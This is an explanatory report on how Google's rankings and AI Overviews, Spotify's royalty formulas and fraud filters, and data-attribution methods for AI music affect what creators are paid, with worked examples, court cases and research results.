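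### When Google ranks its own services

A publisher can also lose its place to Google's own services. The 2017 decision found that after Google demoted rival shopping sites, traffic to some of them suddenly dropped by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google still ranks its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, in breach of the DMA. The services include shopping comparison, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. The Commission ordered Google to stop and provided for periodic penalties if it doesn't. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports fines of €890 million that day. The Commission had opened the case in March 2024, so the publishers and travel sites that complained waited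 28 months for a decision.

The British requirement also bans self-preference, but it exempts new features for up to six months after their UK launch. During that time, Google needn't rank them by the same criteria as rivals' equivalent products. Google argued that it needs live data to find out where a new feature belongs on the page. Movement for an Open Web, a group that campaigns against Google's power over the web, called the draft exemption too broad and said it shouldn't let Google innovate in ways that shut out rivals. Siinda, a trade body for search and local-information businesses, argued that the draft rule already left Google free to innovate as long as it didn't use innovation to discriminate.

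The CMA narrowed the exemption after these comments. It now covers new features but not improvements to old ones, and applies only as far as strictly necessary for testing. Google wanted to be able to extend it by notifying the CMA, but will need its approval.

A travel site that lost half its visitors for even six months would lose a quarter of its yearly traffic, and might close before Google applied the ordinary criteria. The test could also favour the new feature. A Google flight tool near the top of the page would collect many clicks just because of its position, and Google might treat them as evidence that it belonged there. The CMA could ask Google to show each new feature in several positions and compare the results, which would help to separate the feature's usefulness from the effect of its position.

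### Being named in an AI answer

A publisher can keep its position in Google's results and still lose visitors. Google now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a study of 900 American adults who had let it track their browsing that March. When a search produced a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to the results page, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

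That is 800 clicks on ordinary results per 10,000 visits with a summary, and 1,500 per 10,000 without. Some of the gap may come from the kind of search, since Google tends to write summaries for questions, and a person who asks a simple question may not need a website. Google disputed the study's method. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, told the CMA in 2025 that the summaries had cut click-through rates by as much as 89%, but that is the worst case reported by a company with an interest in the outcome.

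Publishers had little choice about supplying material for the summaries, because Google used the same crawler to collect pages for its AI and for ordinary search. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement, which took effect on 3 December and requires Google to let publishers refuse. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June covers both training, in which a model learns from pages, and *grounding*, in which it consults them while writing an answer. A publisher can withhold a whole section of its site from AI search answers, and from 3 March 2027 it will be able to withhold single pages. Google may not punish a publisher for refusing by lowering its site's ordinary ranking. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Google will offer the controls worldwide.

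It is risky for a single publisher to refuse to let Google summarize its articles. If ten newspapers cover the same story and one withdraws, Google can write its summary from the other nine, and the newspaper that withdrew loses its link and gains few readers. It would do better if many refused together, because the summary would then be worse or missing.

To choose sensibly, a publisher has to know what the AI answers bring it. Google must report how often they show its pages, how often people click, and the click-through rate. According to the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a short guide to the rules, Google can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chat-style search. Many publishers wanted separate figures, but Google replied that people move between the two and that separate figures would fluctuate too much to be useful.

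Combined figures can mislead, as this invented example shows:

| | AI Overviews: clicks / times shown | AI Mode: clicks / times shown | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 100 / 10,000 (1.0%) | 50 / 1,000 (5.0%) | 150 / 11,000 (1.4%) |
| February | 50 / 10,000 (0.5%) | 300 / 10,000 (3.0%) | 350 / 20,000 (1.8%) |

The click-through rate fell in both features, but the combined rate rose because AI Mode, where people click more, grew. The publisher would see an improvement and might stay in, even though its links were doing worse in each feature. Google must also label visits from AI answers, which will help publishers judge the value of those visits by checking how long the readers stay or how much they buy. The label won't show which feature sent each reader.

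The requirement also obliges Google to take reasonable steps to name sources clearly and accurately and to give readers a way to reach them. The CMA's draft guidance had referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it is inherently difficult to tell which sources do, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. In its reasons for the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and the task technically hard, and it removed the term. Google therefore has to credit its sources accurately without an agreed test of what counts as a source, which would matter even more if money depended on it.

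A few publishers asked for a process to correct wrong credits in AI answers. The CMA refused because Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of the several billion websites in its index. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers, and to the publisher's right to withdraw the affected pages. But if Google credits a newspaper's investigation to a rival that rewrote it, withdrawing the original would leave Google with only the rival's version to draw on.

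## How is a streaming royalty worked out, and who can check it?

The formula for streaming royalties is public, unlike Google's ranking formula, and simple enough to work out on paper. Musicians still can't check their pay, because the figures in the formula depend on confidential licences, software that removes fake plays, and a recommender that influences what people hear. In the United States, songwriters have a body that can legally audit the services. Performers usually have to rely on their label or distributor, and a rapper who challenged Spotify's count in court lost in October 2026.

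### Two ways to divide $20

Most services use a *pro-rata* formula. They put the subscription and advertising money into a pool and pay each artist by their share of all plays:

artist's pay = pool × (plays of the artist / plays of everyone)

A *user-centric* formula divides each subscriber's fee separately, among only the artists that subscriber played:

artist's pay = the sum, over all subscribers, of fee × (their plays of the artist / all their plays)

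Suppose a service has two subscribers who pay $10 each. One plays artist A 90 times, and the other plays artist B 10 times. Under the pro-rata formula, A has 90 of the 100 plays and gets $18, while B gets $2. This means $8 of the $10 paid by B's listener goes to A, whom she has never played. Under the user-centric formula, each artist gets the whole fee of their one listener, so both get $10.

People who think every play should earn the same will prefer the pro rata formula, which pays 20 cents a play here. The user-centric formula pays 11 cents for a play of A and a dollar for a play of B, which makes sense if a listener's money should go only to what she plays.

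The formulas also differ in how much money a cheat can take. Suppose the owner of a third track, C, opens an account for $10 and has a program play C 900 times.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro rata, two subscribers | $18 | $2 | |
| Pro rata, with the cheat's account | $2.70 | $0.30 | $27 |
| User-centric, two subscribers | $10 | $10 | |
| User-centric, with the cheat's account | $10 | $10 | $10 |

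Under pro rata payment, C's owner spends $10 and gets $27, with the extra $17 coming from A and B. Under user-centric payment, he gets back only his own money, less whatever the service keeps. If he used free accounts, he could redirect only the advertising money those accounts brought in.

But artists would find user-centric payments harder to check. If B's listener had also played ten songs by other people, B would get $5 instead of $10 for the same ten plays. To check her pay, B would need to know everything that each of her listeners played. Under pro rata she needs only her own plays, the total number of plays and the size of the pool, and a service could publish the last two without revealing what any listener played.

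Simulations on real listening data suggest that a switch would move less money than this example implies. A 2021 study by France's Centre national de la musique, a public body, used French listening on Deezer and Spotify. It found that the ten most-played artists would have lost about 17% of their royalties. Artists ranked below 10,000th would have gained about 5%, but their royalties were so small that this averaged a few euros a year each. Classical music would have gained 24% and rap would have lost 21%, probably because rap fans play far more tracks per subscription. A 2017 study by Digital Media Finland, using Spotify's Finnish subscribers, found that the top 0.4% of artists got 9.9% of the money pro rata and would have got 5.6% under a user-centric formula. Both studies held people's listening fixed, so they can't predict how labels would respond once a light listener's plays became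 worth more.

### From the pool to the musician

The example leaves out the service's own cut and the companies between the service and the musician. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup* (2025), services kept about 30% of the money from 2020 to 2024, labels 42%, publishers 5%, songwriters 10% and performers 13%. At those rates, the performer would get $2.34 of A's $18.

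Those averages are a poor guide to what any one musician should get. Some performers still have contracts from the days of vinyl and CDs, when a label might keep 80%. A musician can read her contract with her label, but non-disclosure agreements usually prevent her from seeing the label's licence with Spotify. If her payment looks low, she can't tell whether Spotify underpaid the label or the label underpaid her.

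Some of the money did not depend on the formula. In Spotify's early days, the three major labels negotiated advance payments, favourable licences and, at one point, a joint stake of up to 18% in the company. Any rise in the value of those shares couldn't be tied to particular songs, so play counts couldn't determine which artists deserved part of it.

### The 1,000-stream threshold

Under a rule that Spotify announced in late 2023, a track earns no recording royalties unless people played it at least 1,000 times in the previous 12 months. Spotify divides the royalties these tracks would have earned among the tracks that qualify. The company says that tracks below the minimum earned about two cents a month on average. Distributors, the companies that deliver independent musicians' tracks to streaming services, usually set a minimum withdrawal of $2 to $50, and banks charge fees, so Spotify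 argues that much of the money never reached an artist.

*Spotify Responds* uses track counts from the data company Luminate to estimate what the rule cost musicians in 2024. Its author, Tony van Veen, runs Disc Makers, which sells CDs and vinyl to independent musicians.

| Plays in 2024 | Tracks | Assumed average plays | Royalties at 0.33 cents a play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 93.2 million | 2 | $0.6 million |
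| 11–100 | 47.7 million | 40 | $6.3 million |
| 101–999 | 34.6 million | 350 | $40 million |

That makes about $47 million, but the averages are van Veen's guesses. The total would be about $35 million if tracks in the last row averaged 250 plays, and about $58 million if they averaged 450.

Spotify disputed some of the track counts. It said more than 1.34 million songs had passed a million streams, while van Veen put the number at about half a million, though Spotify's figure may cover a song's whole life rather than one year. But Spotify also said that tracks below the threshold made up about 0.5% of streams, which comes to about $50 million of a royalty pool of more than $10 billion. Van Veen and Spotify therefore roughly agree on how much money was moved, but disagree about whether it should have been moved.

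Spotify's argument about withdrawals works for a musician with one little-played song, but it can fail for a musician with many, because the threshold applies to each track while distributors pay out on the whole account. A band with 40 songs at 900 plays each loses about $119 a year, more than any of the withdrawal minimums Spotify mentions.

In *Rethinking Royalties*, CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, collected reactions from researchers linked to it. Joost Poort thought it fair to weigh tiny payments against the cost of making them, to the benefit of rights holders in general. Amy Thomas was more worried that Spotify could set an arbitrary threshold at all. Ula Furgal argued that paying zero is hard to reconcile with the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which calls for appropriate and proportionate pay. Konstantinos Stylianou noted that competition law could help small artists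 only if Spotify dominates its market, which is uncertain if it competes with YouTube, radio and records as well as other streaming services.

Any artist can read the threshold rule and look up their own plays. This helps them plan, for instance by promoting a song that has reached 900 plays, but gives them no way to contest the rule if they think the threshold is wrong.

### Plays that don't count

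The formula is supposed to count only genuine plays. Spotify has said that it removes artificial streams from its public numbers daily and penalises labels and distributors for "flagrant" cases, according to *Eric Dwayne Collins v. Spotify USA, Inc* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2026). The 1,000-stream threshold is also meant to deter people from spreading fake plays over many tracks. Spotify doesn't publish how it recognises fake plays, and bot operators could use that information to avoid detection if it did.

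If 1% of the plays Spotify counted were fake, about $100 million of a $10 billion pool would go to the wrong people. A musician who should have earned $5,000 would get $4,950, and nobody would notice the $50 difference on a royalty statement.

A filter can also throw out real plays. Suppose 2% of 100 million plays are fake, and the filter catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly rejects 1% of the real plays. It removes 1.8 million fake plays and 980,000 real ones, so more than a third of the plays it removes are real. The service could still truthfully report that the filter classifies almost 99% of plays correctly.

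Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in April 2026 that people were uploading nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks to it every day, more than 44% of all new music. It classed 85% of the streams of those tracks as fraudulent and excluded them from royalties (Music Business Worldwide, 2026). Deezer's software determines both which tracks are AI-generated and which plays are fake. The 85% figure is good evidence that Deezer attributes most of these streams to bots, but outsiders have no separate record of which listeners were human.

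A criminal case can provide a rare outside check. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, over a scheme that allegedly used bots to bring in $10 million from streaming. Spotify says only about $60,000 of this came from its service. Its filters may have worked well against Smith, or he may have sent most of the bots to other services.

A musician whose real plays Spotify has rejected will find it hard to challenge the decision. Spotify penalizes her label or distributor, which may pass the cost on to her or drop her music, so she must first persuade a company that didn't make the decision. She may have fake plays she never paid for, because a bot operator can add a stranger's songs to a playlist to make the listening look natural. She could show that a concert or a viral video explains a jump in her plays, but she can't show that the accounts belonged to people,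 since only Spotify has their records. American credit bureaus must delete whatever they can't verify, but that rule doesn't cover play counts.

Rejecting plays can also cost a track more than those plays earned. If Spotify removes 60 plays from a track with 1,050, the track drops to 990 and loses all its royalties, about $3.47, instead of just the 20 cents those 60 plays earned.

### Paying for a recommendation

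A streaming service's recommender affects how many plays a musician gets. The UK government commissioned research on whether streaming algorithms treat musicians unfairly. The 2023 report found the evidence mixed and sometimes inconclusive, according to *The government's work on music streaming*.

Spotify also lets labels and artists pay for better placement through Discovery Mode. They choose tracks for Spotify to recommend more often and accept 30% less in royalties for the plays that result. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* (2026) points out that listeners don't see this arrangement. American law bans undisclosed payments for airplay on radio and television, but Spotify isn't a broadcaster.

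A track that would have had 1,000 plays from these recommendations anyway needs about 1,430 to earn as much at the lower rate. An artist can count her plays after joining, but she can't see how many she would have had otherwise. Spotify could find out by withholding the extra promotion from some listeners at random, though it would be testing a product it sells.

If everyone joins, nobody gains an advantage. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are musicians competing for the same recommendations, and all three sign up. The recommender can't favour each of them over the other two, so they might get the same plays as before for 30% less money. Any one of them who then quit would risk losing plays to the other two.

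### The songwriters' auditor

Each stream produces two kinds of royalty, one for the recording and one for the song. American services with the standard federal licence for songs pay *mechanical royalties* to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which passes them on to songwriters and publishers.

According to the US Copyright Office's *Audit Notices Under the Music Modernization Act*, the MLC may periodically audit the services, and owners of songs may audit the MLC. Under these rules a songwriter can't audit Spotify herself, and a singer who didn't write or own the song can't audit either Spotify or the MLC. In January 2024 the MLC (2024) gave notice that it would audit services that had started using the licence in 2021. Hypebot's *MLC to audit Spotify, others on behalf of songwriters, publishers* reports that the audits cover 2021 to 2023, that the audited services include Spotify,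 Apple and Amazon, and that the MLC will pass any underpayment it recovers to the rights holders.

Two months later the MLC had a new problem that recounting plays could not have revealed. Spotify had added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its Premium plans and began reporting the plans as bundles of music and books. For a bundle, the federal rules count only part of the subscription price as music revenue. Roughly, a service splits the price according to what each part would cost on its own.

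Suppose a plan that bundles music and audiobooks costs $11, while music alone would also cost $11 and audiobooks alone would cost $10. Then 11/21 of the price, or $5.76, counts as music, a cut of almost half. If audiobooks alone cost $3, 11/14 of the price, or $8.64, would count. A service can therefore lower songwriters' pay by setting a high price for audiobooks, even if few subscribers asked for them.

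The MLC sued Spotify in May 2024, saying that the change had cut the revenue used to calculate royalties by almost 50%. The MLC has a right to inspect Spotify's figures, but the law bars it from disclosing how far the royalties fell, even to the songwriters it represents. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the MLC had to cite *Billboard*'s estimate of about $150 million for 2025.

In January 2025 Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case, ruling that the audiobooks were worth enough to make Premium a bundle. That September she let the MLC amend its complaint, according to Music Business Worldwide's *MLC can file amended complaint in ‘bundling’ lawsuit against Spotify, court says* (2025). The MLC now argues that Spotify manipulated the audiobook price used in the calculation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spotify Faces Refreshed Suit Over Royalty Math After Bundle Win* (2025).

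Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let the MLC appeal the bundle ruling before the rest of the case is over. She also threw out Spotify's defence that the MLC had singled it out while ignoring similar practices elsewhere, because the law doesn't require the MLC to pursue every service at the same time. The MLC's right to bring the case is therefore fairly secure. But more than two years after it sued, the court still hadn't decided whether Spotify had calculated the royalties correctly.

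### Britain's voluntary code

Britain has tried to make the industry more transparent through an agreement. Twelve trade bodies, representing musicians, labels, publishers and streaming services among others, signed a transparency code that took effect on 31 July 2024. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Industry Transparency Code on Music Streaming announced by government* says the code sets standards for contracts, licensing deals, royalty payments, usage data, audit rights and communication with musicians.

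A musician who thinks a company has fallen short of the code can use its complaints and escalation procedure. This is more than most performers had before, and it applies to labels and distributors, where some underpayments happen. But the code is voluntary, so a musician still needs a contract or a law to force a company to show its accounts. The Intellectual Property Office doesn't list recommenders among the code's subjects. The office meets the signatories every six months and planned a first review for early 2025 and a formal evaluation of the code's impact for 2026.

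### A listener sent to arbitration

In November 2025 Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber, sued the company over Discovery Mode. She argued that Spotify passes off paid promotion as personal recommendations and should tell listeners when money has influenced what it recommends. She wanted to sue on behalf of other subscribers too, and put her own loss at $5 to $21.

On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent the case to private arbitration and permanently dismissed the class claims. Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms when she opened her account and kept using the service after two notices of changes to them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* (2026). The terms bar subscribers from suing as a group.

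The judge didn't decide whether Discovery Mode is lawful. The IP Press objects that Spotify chose the arbitration company and modified its rules. If many subscribers bring claims at once, each side's lawyers pick 25 cases to go first while the others wait. Hardly anyone will spend months in arbitration over $21, so a listener's right to complain about the recommender is of little practical use. Capolongo's suit was also about what listeners should know, so a musician who wanted to learn how much Discovery Mode had moved her rivals up would have to bring a different case.

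### A rapper with no right to a correct count

The rapper RBX (Eric Dwayne Collins) came closest to challenging the play count itself. In November 2025 he sued Spotify in California, alleging that it let bots play other artists' music billions of times a month, reducing his share of the royalty pool. His main example was Drake. Collins claimed that a substantial part of Drake's roughly 37 billion streams between January 2022 and September 2025 was fake, but he didn't sue Drake or accuse him of wrongdoing.

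Spotify asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge has to accept the plaintiff's plausible factual allegations and decide whether they would support a legal claim. In June 2026 Judge Josephine Staton decided that Collins's did not. Under California law, a company usually has no duty to protect someone from what other people do, unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Collins argued that he depended on Spotify because it alone can see the streaming data and stop the bots.

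Staton replied that a platform can be expected to know more than its users, and that this doesn't by itself create a duty to protect them. She distinguished Spotify from companies that exist largely to keep other people's money or information safe, such as banks. Collins had put his music on Spotify to make money, and she saw their relationship as an ordinary commercial one.

The comparison with banks is closer than this suggests, because Spotify keeps the only full record of what Collins has earned, and an error in someone else's account can reduce his earnings. But the bank cases are about money that already belongs to the customer, while Collins was asking for a larger share of a pool that Spotify hadn't yet divided.

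Staton also found it unclear how much artificial streaming had harmed Collins himself. Collins would have needed Spotify's records to show that, and plaintiffs normally get such records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss.

Staton gave RBX another chance, and he filed a new complaint in July. According to Complete Music Update's *RBX re-files and ramps up lawsuit accusing Spotify of “intentionally ignoring fraud”* (2026), he alleged that Spotify deliberately overlooked fake plays of its biggest stars, and that fraud diverted at least $600 million over almost four years. Even if that estimate is right, a musician with one in every 100,000 plays would have lost about $6,000 in all, which is a lot to an independent artist but far less than a lawsuit costs.

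On 23 October 2026 Staton dismissed the case permanently. She again found that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from bots and rejected the claim of selective enforcement, according to Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*. ROMBO Magazine's *Judge Permanently Dismisses Lawsuit Accusing Spotify of Ignoring Fake Drake Streams* (2026) reports that one of Collins's lawyers said an appeal was likely. No court has examined whether the plays were fake.

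Collins sued for negligence and unfair competition. A label or distributor with its own licence might be able to sue Spotify for breach of contract instead. The big labels do have an interest in stopping bots, and Law360's *Sony, Universal Join Push Against Music Streaming Fraud* reports that Sony and Universal joined a new industry group against streaming fraud in September 2026. But the major labels have about 80% of the recorded music market, and if Collins is right that Spotify goes easy on its biggest stars, some of the money he says he lost went to those stars' labels.

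## Can anyone measure how much a work contributed to an AI output?

Spotify can count plays, even if nobody else can check the count. An AI company that wants to pay musicians for their influence on a generated song has nothing similar to count, because training leaves a model with billions of adjusted numbers instead of a library of recordings. The company has to estimate what the model would have produced without each musician's work. Researchers can find this out for small models by retraining them without that work. For larger models they have estimates that are better than chance, but in the most direct test on music so far, these were too noisy to set anyone's pay. It is easier to test the influence of sources that an AI system looks up while answering. Some companies already sell attribution to the music industry, with little public evidence of how accurate it is.

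### Sharing $10 between two musicians

Suppose a company trains a model on Ana's and Ben's songs, and the model's music earns $10. It would have earned $6 if the model had been trained on Ana's songs alone, $2 if trained on Ben's alone, and nothing if trained on neither.

A *leave-one-out* score is the drop in value when one person's work is removed. Without Ana the value falls from $10 to $2, so she scores 8. Without Ben it falls to $6, so he scores 4. The scores add up to 12, but the company earned only $10. This happens because the two catalogues are worth $2 more together than separately, and that $2 is included in both scores.

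The *Shapley value*, which can also help to explain a refused loan, avoids this by averaging what each musician adds over every possible order of joining:

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, then Ben | $6 | $4 |
| Ben, then Ana | $8 | $2 |
| Average | $7 | $3 |

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists four conditions and says only this method satisfies all four. The shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, anyone who adds nothing gets nothing, and a person's share of two outputs together is the sum of their shares of each.

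The company could instead scale down the leave-one-out scores to add up to $10, and pay Ana $6.67 and Ben $3.33. But this fails when works duplicate each other. If Ana's and Ben's songs were so alike that either catalogue alone would earn the full $10, removing one would change nothing, so both would score zero. The Shapley value would give them $5 each. Dai and Gifford had the same problem in their image experiments, where leaving out any one artist often made almost no difference.

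However, the company would need more than a million versions of the model to calculate the Shapley value for 20 musicians, one for every possible combination of them, while leave-one-out would need 21.

Nobody can observe what a model trained without Ana's song would have earned, so researchers usually measure something else. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much her song changes the probability that the model would generate a given piece of music. If the full model gives a melody a probability of two in a million, and a model trained without her song gives it one in a million, her score is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The scores for individual notes add up to the score for the melody, so the company can also work out her score for just the four bars a customer uses. But the method doesn't determine how many cents a score of 0.69 is worth.

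### Estimating the effect of one song

Commercial developers can't retrain a large model for every song, so attribution software works from the finished model. The standard technique is the *influence function*, which a toy model can illustrate. This model has a single adjustable number, and training sets it to the average tempo of three songs. They run at 100, 110 and 150 beats per minute, so the number settles at 120. The software estimates the effect of the fastest song like this:

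1. Measure how hard the song pulls on the model. Its tempo is 30 above the model's number, so the pull is 30.
2. Divide by how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change. In this model the resistance is 1, so the answer is still 30.
3. Divide by the number of songs, which gives 10.
4. Multiply by how much the output depends on the number. If the output is simply the tempo of the next generated song, this factor is 1.

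By this estimate, the song raised the output by 10 beats per minute. Without it, the average of the other two songs is 105, so it actually raised the output by 15. The estimate is poor because the method assumes a small change, and removing the song takes away a third of the data. With 1,000 songs, the estimate would be 0.030 and the true effect 0.03003.

In a real model, the pull is a list, called a *gradient*, with one entry for every adjustable number. The resistance is a table with an entry for every pair of those numbers. A model with a billion adjustable numbers would need a table with a billion billion entries, so researchers have found several ways to shrink the problem.

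- TRAK replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of random weighted sums of its entries. Two songs that pull the model in similar directions have similar sums, so the software can compare the short lists.
- LoGra exploits the fact that a song's pull on one layer of the network is made of products of two short lists, the signals entering the layer and the corrections coming back to it. It compresses both lists before multiplying them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it never has to write out the million entries.
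- EKFAC, roughly speaking, replaces the table for each layer with two much smaller tables. For the same layer, this reduces a trillion entries to about two million.

Programmers often drop constants such as the division in step 3, and the formula that Deng and colleagues use omits it. Leaving out the division multiplies every song's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but payments change if the company pays a cent per point.

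### Better than chance

Deng and colleagues tested TRAK and LoGra on two models that generate notes rather than sound, one trained on classical piano pieces and the other on melodies and chords from pop songs. They removed random groups of pieces, retrained the models, and compared the order of the real effects with the order of the estimates. On a scale where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated, TRAK scored 0.30 for the piano pieces and 0.37 for the pop songs, and LoGra scored 0.35 and 0.41.

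They conclude that such methods are a workable substitute for retraining. That seems generous if the scores will set someone's pay, because a rank correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the rankings. The test also measured the effects of large groups of pieces, so it didn't show how well the methods measure one musician's contribution.

Paying musicians whose songs sound like the output would not reliably pay them for their influence on it. Deng and colleagues tried three programs that rate musical similarity, and the ratings had correlations of 0.01 to 0.07 with the retraining results. Human listeners gave ratings much like those of one of the programs. Similarity did pick out the few most influential pieces. But some pieces that sounded like the output had made the model less likely to produce it, and removing influential pieces that sounded different made the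 model much less likely to produce it. Ben may therefore have shaped a generated song in ways that nobody can hear. If Ana hears her style in the song, she may be right about the resemblance and still get little under a royalty based on influence.

The allocation rule makes a large difference to who gets the money. Deng and colleagues divided imaginary royalties for 500 generated pieces among 28,000 training pieces, using the same scores with different allocation rules. When the royalties for each generated piece went only to its highest-scoring training piece, the best-paid 1% of training pieces received 60% of the money. When the royalties were split equally among its top 500 training pieces, the best-paid 1% received 2.6%.

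The newest methods for images are faster and better at finding influential works. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) had a model generate images, removed the training images whose influence scores were in the top 2% for any of them, retrained the model, and generated the images again from the same random starting point. The targeted removal changed an image more than a random removal of the same size in 78% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the collection, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A faster version reached 75% to 86% and can identify the influential images in milliseconds, before the model has finished generating the new image.

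However, this method gets its accuracy partly by discarding information that a payment scheme needs. Liu and colleagues left out how strongly each training image influenced the model because including it made the ranking worse. They also trained the fast version to copy the order of the scores but not their size. If it ranks Ana first and Ben second, Ana's influence might be 1% greater than Ben's or a hundred times greater. Liu and colleagues warn that the scores alone don't establish that anyone is entitled to compensation.

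### The 22-catalogue test

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether scores were good enough to base payments on. They took Stable Audio Open, a publicly available music generator, and trained it further on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist's catalogue. They generated 200 clips with the full version and measured an artist's true contribution to a clip by how much worse the version without that artist was at reproducing it.

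Removing an artist made the model worse in 97.6% of the 4,400 cases, so the contributions were real. They then compared these with the estimates from EKFAC and from D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK for models that generate sound or images:

| | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with true contributions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Typical change in score per unit of true contribution | 7,966 | 5.25 |
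| Artists whose scores had the wrong sign | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with more signal than noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

This supports only part of their finding, mentioned earlier, that methods can rank creators similarly and still give them very different scores. Both methods ranked the artists in close to random order, and two nearly random orders need not be similar. Compared directly, the methods agreed only moderately about which artists' contributions they could detect (rank correlation 0.51).

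For the same contribution, EKFAC's typical score is about 1,500 times D-TRAK's. If a company pays in proportion to the score, an artist could get $1 or $1,500 depending on which software the company uses. Dividing a fixed pool would cancel out a multiplier that was the same for everyone, but here the multiplier varied from artist to artist and was negative for some.

A wrong sign means that the artist's scores tended to be lower on the clips to which she had contributed more, so a royalty based on them would tend to pay her less for those clips. One classical artist with 31 tracks had a wrong sign under EKFAC, but was the only artist whom D-TRAK measured well enough to justify a royalty. A company could correct for the multipliers if it knew them, but it would have to find them by retraining the model without each artist, which would make the estimates unnecessary.

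Zhang and colleagues also ran a pilot with 100 artists' melodies and chords, using LoGra and TRAK. LoGra did clearly better, but no artist had more signal than noise under either method. The scales of the two methods also differed by a factor of about ten trillion. The same methods had scored 0.37 and 0.41 on this kind of pop data in the earlier test. The results are probably compatible, because predicting the effect of removing a large random group is easier than measuring how one artist's contribution varies from output to output.

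The audio test used 200 clips, which left most individual artists' results too uncertain to distinguish from no correlation, so the count of six wrong signs could change in a larger study. The researchers removed only music they had added themselves, so the test left out everyone whose work had gone into the original Stable Audio Open. It also measured influence on the model, which may differ from what listeners hear.

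### A royalty or a fixed fee?

Zhang and colleagues use these measurements to choose a contract. The company pays each musician a fixed fee plus a royalty, which is a percentage of the revenue that the score credits to the musician. Musicians prefer steady income to income that jumps around, and a number called *risk aversion* says how strongly. *Informativeness* is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the score rises by one point. The recommended royalty is:

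royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1

If the score is correct on average and its errors are random, informativeness is *s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. When the signal and noise are equally strong, *s* is 1 and informativeness is a half. For a musician with a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate is then 25%.

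The rule weighs the benefit of pay that follows contribution against the cost of an unsteady income. The benefit grows in proportion to the royalty rate, while the cost grows with its square. In arbitrary units, for the musician with a rate of 25%:

| Royalty rate | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 |

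More noise makes the musician's income from any royalty less steady, while the royalty's benefit stays the same. The best royalty rate therefore falls, and the fixed fee makes up more of the pay. The typical artist in the audio test had an *s* of about 0.05, which gives a royalty of about 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the signal would have to become 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise to recover even half of the loss from poor measurement.

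Competition might not produce that improvement. In their model, each musician licenses to only one company, and the company with the second-best measurements earns nothing from improving them until it overtakes the leader.

The fixed-fee result also depends on the researchers' assumption, in the "benefit" column, that somebody wants pay to follow contribution. A company that cares only about its profit wouldn't offer a royalty even if its scores were perfect, because royalties make a musician's income uncertain and the company would have to raise her fixed fee to compensate. Zhang and colleagues prove this before introducing their own criterion. So even with better attribution, companies would pay royalties only if a regulator, a collecting society or the musicians insisted on them.

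The best royalty rate can depend heavily on the criterion used to choose it. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues model musicians who put more effort into their work when royalties reward it. In their example, the best rate is then about 98%, compared with at most 38% under the main rule. The calculation assumes that scores are right on average, which the audio test contradicts, and that musicians would work harder for AI royalties, which seems doubtful while these are a small part of their income.

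Noise is a reason to pay a fixed fee, but it doesn't determine how large the fee should be. In the model, the company pays a musician just enough to make her sign, which is what she would earn by refusing. Suppose Ana earns $500 a month from her recordings, and AI music trained on other people's songs would take $200 of that whether or not she signs. She would accept $300. The more the AI cuts her income, the less the company has to offer her. A major label whose catalogue the company can't do without could bargain for more.

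### Sources that the system reads

Crediting articles is easier when an AI system looks them up to write an answer, because the operator can rerun the system without an article instead of retraining it. This is still difficult because there are many combinations of articles. Six articles can be combined in 64 ways.

Patel and colleagues' method, MaxShapley, avoids these reruns. A language model divides the finished answer into its main points and rates how well each article supports each one. The method scores a group of articles by the best support any of them gives each point, then calculates Shapley shares from those scores.

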